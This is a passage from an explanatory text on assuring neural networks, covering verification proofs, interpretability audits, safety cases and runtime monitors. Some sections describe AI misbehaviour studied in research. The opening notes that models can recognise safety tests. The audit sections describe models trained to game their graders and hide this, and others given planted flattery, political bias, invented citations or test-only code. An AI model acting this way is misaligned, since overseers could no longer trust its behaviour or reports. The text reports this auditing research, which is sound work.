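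Testers can make their tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying requests from real users. This works best for routine questions. Requests for help with a bioweapon are rare in real use and common in safety tests, so a model may recognise the test from the subject alone. Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal signal that it is in a test and see whether its answers get worse, but this requires access to the weights.

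## Looking inside the trained model: proofs and interpretability

An assessor with access to a network's weights can sometimes use a computer program to prove that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a given range, which no number of individual tests can do. Researchers call this formal verification. In interpretability, researchers study the numbers inside the network while it runs and try to work out how it reaches its outputs. This doesn't require an exact description of what the network must do, as a proof does, but the results are much less certain.

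### A proof small enough to do by hand

Verification starts from a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs meet theirs. Imagine a toy network that makes the steering wheel vibrate when a car drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the car's distance from the centre in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Two units feed the output y, the strength of the vibration:

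h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a vibration stronger than 1.5 would startle drivers. The engineers want to prove that if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1.5.

The quickest method passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require the car to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at the same time.

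Splitting the problem into two cases gives a better bound. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and h₁ equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and h₂ equals −x, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover every x, so the property holds for all the infinitely many positions within a metre of the centre.

Each split decides whether a unit is on (passing its sum along) or off (giving zero). A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a program can't check them all. But a tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

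y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out because the lines, unlike the intervals, show how each unit depends on x. In deeper networks the lines become looser with each layer, so modern tools calculate them first and split units only where the result is still too loose.

### Collision warnings for drones

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five inputs describing the situation of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

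Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete failure to study. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. It delays splitting units for as long as possible, and often had to split only about a tenth of them. The search can still take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

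The tests of Reluplex covered ten properties. One was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, within stated limits on distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved that for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. For one network, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table that the network was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

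One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away. It failed on 35 networks, and the engineers then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may advise an aircraft already in a turn to continue it. The error was in the property, so a proof that the networks satisfied it would not have been evidence of safety.

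### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have held a yearly contest for verification tools, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

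Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of about two minutes for each problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, finished many of these proofs in about two seconds. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the contest. The table shows its results on seven of the tasks.

| Network | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
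|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16), 138 million weights | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced object detector (YOLO), images of 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 weights | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photo classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
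| Image generator joined to a distance estimator, up to 68 million weights | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every problem for the largest network in the contest, though some of those let only a single pixel vary. It left more than a third of the problems unsettled for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer weights. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and its layers contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z).)

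The result for traffic signs is the most worrying for carmakers. The tools had to determine whether changing each pixel by up to a set limit, which ranged from 1 to 15 steps of brightness, could alter the sign that the network recognised. No tool proved any image safe from such changes, and α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the recognised sign in 36 of the 45 problems. These networks use only +1 or −1 as weights to save memory and energy, so other sign classifiers may do better.

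Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this can make the network less accurate. One of the classifiers in the fifth row, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. It classifies 57% of the photographs correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 90% right. α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of all the photographs were both correctly classified and safe from such changes.

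### Mistakes in the proofs

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the main part of the contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 of these, largely because of a last-minute bug, and another had 94. The winner had one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

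Contest organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the organisers had almost no way to tell whether ACT was much better than its rivals or sometimes wrong. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

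The network in the proof also differs slightly from the network in the car. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real chips round numbers, and two chips may round differently. An input that barely satisfies a property on one computer can therefore violate it on another. The organisers dealt with this by specifying the exact software used to check counterexamples. An assessor would need a proof with enough margin to cover rounding on the car's own computer.

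### Proofs about pixels and claims about people

Most of the contest's image tasks use the same kind of property. For a particular image I and a small number δ, it says that

if every pixel of I′ is within δ of the same pixel in I, then the network gives I′ the same label as I

Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, but all of them look nearly identical to I. It doesn't cover an image of the same person turned sideways a second later, because turning changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. It also doesn't show that the label is right. If the detector misses a man in dark clothes, a verifier might prove that it also misses him in every slightly brighter or darker version of the picture.

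The detector task in the table was slightly more demanding, requiring at least one of the network's boxes to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence under any small change to the image. A carmaker could use this to show that camera noise won't make its detector lose a pedestrian it has already found. No verifier can prove the most important property, that the detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian looks like.

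ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, which each have a meaning that a single pixel lacks. An engineer can therefore write "the intruder is directly ahead and close" as a range for each input.

The task with the image generator tries to get around this. Its designers trained one network to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, using one input for the distance and four for other variations. They connected it to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance across a range of scenes. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, which may not include a cyclist in fog, for example. If that network draws a vehicle at the wrong distance, the property itself is wrong.

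Language raises the same difficulty. One task in the contest uses two tiny networks, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each message into 30 numbers. The designers collected rewordings of a message, drew the smallest box around their numbers, and asked whether the tiny network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. However, a rewording that nobody collected may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which is far larger than either network.

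### Reading a network's activations

Interpretability researchers work mainly with activations, the numbers that the units output while the network processes a particular input. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from the activations. To find out whether a detector registers fog, researchers could record its activations a on many foggy and clear images and fit weights w and a constant b so that

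w · a + b > 0 for fog, and < 0 for clear air

If the probe also works on new images, the network contains information about fog but doesn't necessarily use it. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since a more complicated probe might have found it.

A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that limit. They are networks trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

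a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps almost all the f's at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest, guess what it represents, and give it a name, such as "criticism of governments".

Researchers use circuit analysis to try to explain how the parts of a network work together. They look for a small set of components that perform a task, then switch off or replace the others and check whether the network can still do it. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 components that find the names, detect which one is repeated, and copy the other.

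### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated grader that scores answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it because it had learned that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

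Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but searching the training data was also very effective. Because the same teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed. The training data is process evidence, so the result supports combining process and artifact evidence at least as much as it supports interpretability.

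A contest between human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

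With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58% without needing the weights. They fed the model varied prompts written by another AI, such as the beginning of a text to continue without the usual chat format. These tools need more than an ordinary chat window, so auditors might be unable to use them if a company offers only its public product.

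Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with their features. But two of the tools that only used prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

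Part of the problem was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. One of the models it investigated cheated on programming problems by writing code that only worked for the given tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

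*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows how clear such clues can be. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Some features responded most strongly to text naming the dessert. On average, the features they found were 5 to 22 times as active when the planted objective was at work as on control text. However, the researchers ranked the features by comparing text that showed the objective with text that didn't, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective can't do.

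All these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted by extra training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. A harmful tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

### When an explanation is wrong or incomplete

Proving an explanation of a model's behaviour is harder than finding clues to it, because in many cases several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well by the field's own tests. The tests also depend on the analyst's choices, such as whether to set a switched-off component to zero or to its average value. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of this kind and found that the evidence for a circuit did not hold up. An explanation that a company files with a regulator may therefore reflect the analyst's choices as much as the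 model, and a second analyst could file a different one in good faith.

The names of features can mislead too. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, so its role remains unclear. A feature labelled "deception" may also respond to fiction, jokes and news about fraud. Switching it off might change how the model writes stories without making the model honest.

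*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a correct explanation may still be incomplete, because researchers can find one real cause of a behaviour and miss others that produce the same result. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only a single token (a word or part of a word), while a dangerous plan may extend over thousands.

A good test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. *Pando* (2026) scores interpretability methods by how much they improve these predictions over methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. This guards against accepting plausible explanations that predict nothing, and against crediting a tool with a discovery that simply questioning the model would have produced. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about small circuits,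 with a language model checking whether the written explanation contains the required evidence. This could expose missing tests, but an explanation that contains all the required evidence can still be wrong.

### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for letting outside auditors see a model's internals. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as still typical of outside evaluations.

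Their argument is only partly about interpretability. An auditor who has the weights can use the same calculus used to train a network to find which small change to an input would do the most harm. Without the weights, the auditor has to guess or estimate this from many queries. Researchers designed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models using open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones.

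An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden rather than removed, because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon but does so after brief fine-tuning, the model already contained the knowledge, and a thief who stole the weights could extract it. An auditor with full access can also test the model and its surrounding filters separately, which is useful because a refusal in an ordinary chat window may come from either.

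Casper and colleagues also think that internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, whereas passing a finite set of tests guarantees nothing about other inputs. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be unlikely to treat the two differently. The logic is sound, but a chatbot that can answer "what did I say about my politics?" has to carry that information somewhere in its activations. A classifier will therefore usually find it, which doesn't show whether the chatbot adapts its answers.

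AuditBench weakens, for now, the claim that interpretability tools improve audits, but it doesn't affect the arguments for access based on attacks and fine-tuning. Formal verification is another reason for access, because its tools compute proofs from the weights.

The main objection to access is that it could lead to leaks. A rival could use stolen weights without paying for the training, and criminals could remove the safeguards. Keeping the weights on the company's computers isn't enough to prevent this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that an evaluator who can see activations and gradients (the derivatives used in training) may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights.

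Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of safeguard. First, the company can run the auditor's programs on its own computers and return only the results. Auditors could develop these programs on a mock version of the model. Because some combinations of results would reveal the weights, the company needs a way to challenge a request and have somebody else decide. Second, auditors can work in a secured room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Third, contracts and laws can punish leaks and bar auditors with conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

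These replies are convincing for on-site inspections, which other industries already use for equally sensitive secrets. They are less convincing for remote access. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such access flexible, complete and secure at once.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit. Such access carries less risk, works for every type of model, and shows how the system behaves. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, which probably depends on the claim they are checking. An auditor can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians in rain by running it on good test images, without seeing its weights. But the auditor has to be able to change a language model's weights to judge what a thief could do with it. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot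 verify the safety claims that AI governance now demands.

### What an assessor could certify today

For a small network with meaningful inputs, an assessor could certify that a property always holds. For an ACAS Xu network, the assessor might certify that the file with a given hash never outputs "clear of conflict" while the five inputs stay within listed ranges. The certificate should name the verifier and the margin for rounding. Ideally, a second, independently built verifier should have reached the same result. Aviation experts would still have to confirm that the property is the right one, and the certificate would not cover the sensors that supply the five inputs.

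For the pedestrian detector, the assessor could certify that on, say, 940 of 1,000 listed images, changing each pixel's brightness by at most one step never makes the detector miss a person it had detected in the original image. Today's tools might not manage this for a full-sized detector, and the figure wouldn't apply to other images or to the next version of the weights. The result would be useful evidence about camera noise but wouldn't replace the tests in fog and darkness.

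Interpretability can't yet support a certificate that a model has no hidden objective. An assessor could responsibly certify that named auditors searched a particular model with listed tools and access, and report how often the same search finds planted behaviours in similar models. That rate matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides a harmful behaviour, and the search finds nothing. If the search finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

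0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was only 22%, which would leave the chance at about 8%. Both figures are optimistic because the investigator had ten guesses and the experiment didn't measure false alarms, since every model in the benchmark had something to find. No such search can rule out a backdoor that its maker has hidden with cryptography.

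A positive finding is more useful than a negative one because assessors can check it. If a feature suggests that a model favours one country's interests, assessors can ask the model the same policy questions about several countries and compare the answers. The certificate can then be based on those answers, which don't depend on whether anyone labelled the feature correctly.

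## Combining both kinds of evidence: assurance cases and safeguards around the network

Test results, proofs and training records each support only part of the claim that a pedestrian detector is safe enough to use. An assurance case, also called a safety case, combines such evidence in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants. They extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

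An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The developer starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the detector, the top claim might be that the car's automatic braking is acceptably safe for pedestrians in daylight on dry city streets.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind |
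|---|---|---|
| Missing fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 is safe enough | Hazard analysis and minutes of its review | Process |
| The detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss | Artifact |
| The test encounters resemble those on city streets | Records of where and when the team filmed them | Process |
| Nobody used the test pictures to train or choose the detector | Data logs and a list of all training runs | Process |
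| The car contains the detector that the testers examined | Matching file hashes | Artifact |
| The car brakes in time once the detector reports a person | Braking tests on a track | Artifact |
| The car rarely brakes hard for nothing | Count of false alarms in road tests | Artifact |
| The system switches itself off in rain and darkness | Tests of the software that checks the conditions | Artifact |

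A critic can challenge a specific part of this case. For example, if the data logs turn out to be incomplete, the 30,000 encounters become much weaker evidence, even though the test result hasn't changed.

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly call evidence "direct" if it shows that the software meets a safety goal, and "backing" if it shows that the direct evidence is sound. Backing evidence includes evidence that the testers examined the delivered version and that the staff were competent. Direct evidence matters more, but a claim normally needs both kinds. Most process evidence in the detector's case is backing evidence. Weaver and colleagues also warn that two pieces of evidence that each cover half of a goal may not cover all of it together. For example, road tests and simulations could both leave out people in wheelchairs.

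A developer can argue that a dangerous software failure is acceptable by showing that it never happens, that it happens rarely enough, or that something else detects and handles it. Nobody can show that a pedestrian detector never misses anyone, so its developers have to argue that misses are rare enough or that another part of the car detects and handles them.

### The same brakes assured twice

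In 2013 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York worked out how to assure an aircraft's wheel-brake software in two ways, with an assurance case and under DO-178B. They compared the two approaches on five criteria: how clear the safety argument is, how easily reviewers can check the work, how predictable certification is, how much training and expertise people need, and how well the approach accommodates new technology.

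The assurance case was clearer, because it linked each piece of evidence to a way the brakes could endanger the aircraft. It also left more room for new techniques. DO-178B was more predictable, because a manufacturer knows the objectives before starting and the industry already has engineers who know how to meet and review them. Reviewers can check a list of objectives more easily than an unfamiliar argument, but they can use the argument to ask whether the objectives are enough.

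The York researchers concluded that the approaches complement each other. Engineers can use a standard to draw on past experience of which evidence to collect, and use the argument to explain how that evidence supports the safety of a particular system. This seems right, but the researchers had helped develop assurance cases, and they compared the approaches only on paper, without measuring whether either leads to safer brakes. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticised both sides because engineers have no consensus on the standards and some people who write assurance cases ignore the knowledge in them.

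### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE's analysts had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's project team and QinetiQ, the company hired as an independent adviser, accepted the work anyway. Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which had reduced the analysis to documenting that belief.

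Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, generalized this objection in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to start by asking how the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

Defenders can reply that Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. Later methods also require the developer to list reasons each claim might be false and answer each one. Process standards have the same weakness, as the PIP implants showed.

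These replies address the call to abandon safety cases, but not Leveson's point about motive. A developer who wants to sell a product still writes the argument, so the safety case depends heavily on a reviewer who is free to reject it. The temptation to assume the system is safe may be greater with neural networks, because a high average score can reassure people as the Nimrod's 30 years in the air did.

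### AMLAS, a method for machine-learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument for AI in cars but leaves developers to work out the details. In 2021, York researchers led by Richard Hawkins published a more detailed method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, and together the stages produce 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence.

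In the first stage, the team decides which of the safety requirements for the whole car depend on the network. In the second, it turns these into measurable requirements, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians. In the third, it specifies what the pictures in the data must contain and divides them into three sets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for independent verification.

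In the fourth stage, the team trains the network and runs its own tests. In the fifth, it verifies the network, by proof or by testing it on pictures that had no influence on the training. In the last stage, the team puts the network into the car, tests the whole system in its operating conditions, and records the errors engineers should expect. If a test fails at any stage, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

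The first three stages mostly produce process evidence and the last three mostly artifact evidence, but the arguments connect them. A test result in the fifth stage counts as evidence only if the requirement from the second stage was right and the data from the third stage were suitable.

### The SMIRK emergency brake

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a complete emergency braking system called SMIRK and published the code, the data and the safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its operating conditions are a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

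A simulated radar tracks whatever is ahead. If the car would hit an object within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then examines any detection before the car brakes. Its main part is a second network that compresses the image of the object and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction works well for objects that resemble the training images, so a large error suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and the cage rejects the detection. Simple rules also check for physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

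The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"), and then set measurable requirements. Engineers from another company, who had not worked on the network, tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Detect pedestrians in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
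| Make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss a pedestrian at least twice in at most 3% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network failed the third requirement without the cage. With the cage, SMIRK met all four requirements, but only under the looser of two versions of the last one in the safety case. The test report allows repeated misses in 3% of sequences, while the list of requirements allows them in only 1%, a limit the system with the cage exceeded.

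The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. Some of the false detections were harmless, because the network had found a real person but drawn the box badly. The misses are more troubling. In the published results by pedestrian type, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. Nobody dressed like him appeared in the training pictures, so the cage treated some images of him as unfamiliar objects. Under SMIRK's rules, an object that the cage has rejected once stays rejected, so a single mistake could stop the car from braking for a road worker at all.

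That didn't happen when the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit a pedestrian who had started 15 metres away. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Good brakes on a dry road should remove most of that speed in the distance available, so the problem was probably not in the network. Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement was only that SMIRK start to brake.

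The images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from a simulator and show only three human figures. They can't establish how the network would perform with the variety of real people. The 93% requirement has a weak basis too. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that it worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries.

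SMIRK was a research project that nobody meant to put in a real car, and few companies publish this much. Still, the case shows that when everything is written down, an outsider can trace a safety claim to the tables behind it and find the construction worker.

### Whole vehicles, and systems that learn by trial and error

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case for the entire vehicle but doesn't prescribe a development process or a minimum test score. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the manufacturer has to address them or, where the standard permits, explain why they don't apply. These lists give a safety case some of the accumulated experience that the York researchers valued in DO-178B.

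The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would show, once the cars are in use, if part of the argument is wrong. For instance, if the case depends on the detector missing fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the cars could record each time another sensor finds a person the detector missed. An independent assessor checks the case, but manufacturers set their own levels of acceptable risk, as they do under ISO/PAS 8800.

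AMLAS covers only networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version adapted for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward when they work. The program generates its own experience as it learns, so there is no fixed set of examples to inspect. The data stage instead produces a training plan, a plan for the developers' tests, and a verification plan written by an independent team.

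The example is a small delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and the permitted chance of hitting an obstacle is apparently 10%. All three requirements concern whole journeys because nobody can say in advance whether a single movement is right. The developers also have to look for conflicts between requirements. For example, a detour around an unsafe zone uses energy, so a badly designed reward could teach the vehicle to drive through the zone.

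Most reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator, so the simulator is part of the evidence. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the vehicle may learn to corner too fast and still pass every test in that simulator. An independent verification plan helps much more if it includes tests on a real floor.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to use safety cases. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four arguments for such a case. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to try to cause one, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable. The third relies on tests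 of behaviour, which are weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

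OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended) and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it also has to protect against misuse by large numbers of customers. Engineers can test whether a sandbox can contain a model without understanding the model's weights, so they can support Clymer's second argument with artifact evidence about the surrounding system. These tests don't show how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

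The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the safety case anyway, so the conditions under which outsiders work matter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, also from November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment at the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Publication matters most if the assessors disagree with the company, since QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod case faced no public scrutiny until after the crash.

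### A simple monitor beside the network

Developers can also design the system so that less depends on the network. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks another component's outputs in use and overrides or blocks unsafe ones. For the pedestrian detector, it could be a short conventional program with its own lidar that brakes whenever an obstacle ahead comes too close for the car to stop comfortably. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration, the shortest stopping distance is

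d = v·t + v² / (2b)

At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, d is about 16.5 metres. The monitor brakes when the gap shrinks to this distance plus a margin. The network can still brake earlier and more gently when it recognises a person.

Programmers can write such a rule, test it and prove it correct like any other software. ISO 26262 also lets them divide an ASIL D requirement between independent components, so that the monitor has to meet ASIL D while the network needs only ordinary quality control, provided the monitor can meet the safety requirement by itself.

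Rushby uses the idea of a possibly perfect program to explain how much a monitor can gain. If the monitor is perfect, the car brakes no matter whom the network misses. If the monitor is flawed, assume the worst, that it fails for exactly the people the network misses. Then

P(car fails to brake) ≤ P(monitor is flawed) × P(network misses)

Unlike the calculation for several versions of one program, this calculation doesn't require failures to be independent. It holds even if a flawed monitor fails at the worst possible moments.

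By the earlier estimate, a car needs to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 29,000 to match human drivers. The table shows how a monitor changes what testers have to demonstrate about the network at 95% confidence, assuming no misses during the test.

| Chance that the monitor is flawed | Miss rate allowed for the network | Test encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 29,000 | 87,000 |
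| 10% | 1 in 2,900 | 8,700 |
| 1% | 1 in 290 | 870 |

The first column is a judgment about how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the monitor, and nobody can measure it directly. The multiplication also assumes that doubts about the monitor are independent of doubts about the network. If a mistaken hazard analysis shaped both, the product would be too optimistic.

Perception is a greater difficulty because the monitor's lidar can't be "perfect", even if its program is. Dark clothes reflect little visible or laser light, so the lidar may have trouble with some of the same people as the camera. Testers would have to measure these joint failures on the complete car, and the table would no longer apply to them. The monitor can't use the network's boxes, because it would then miss everyone the network missed.

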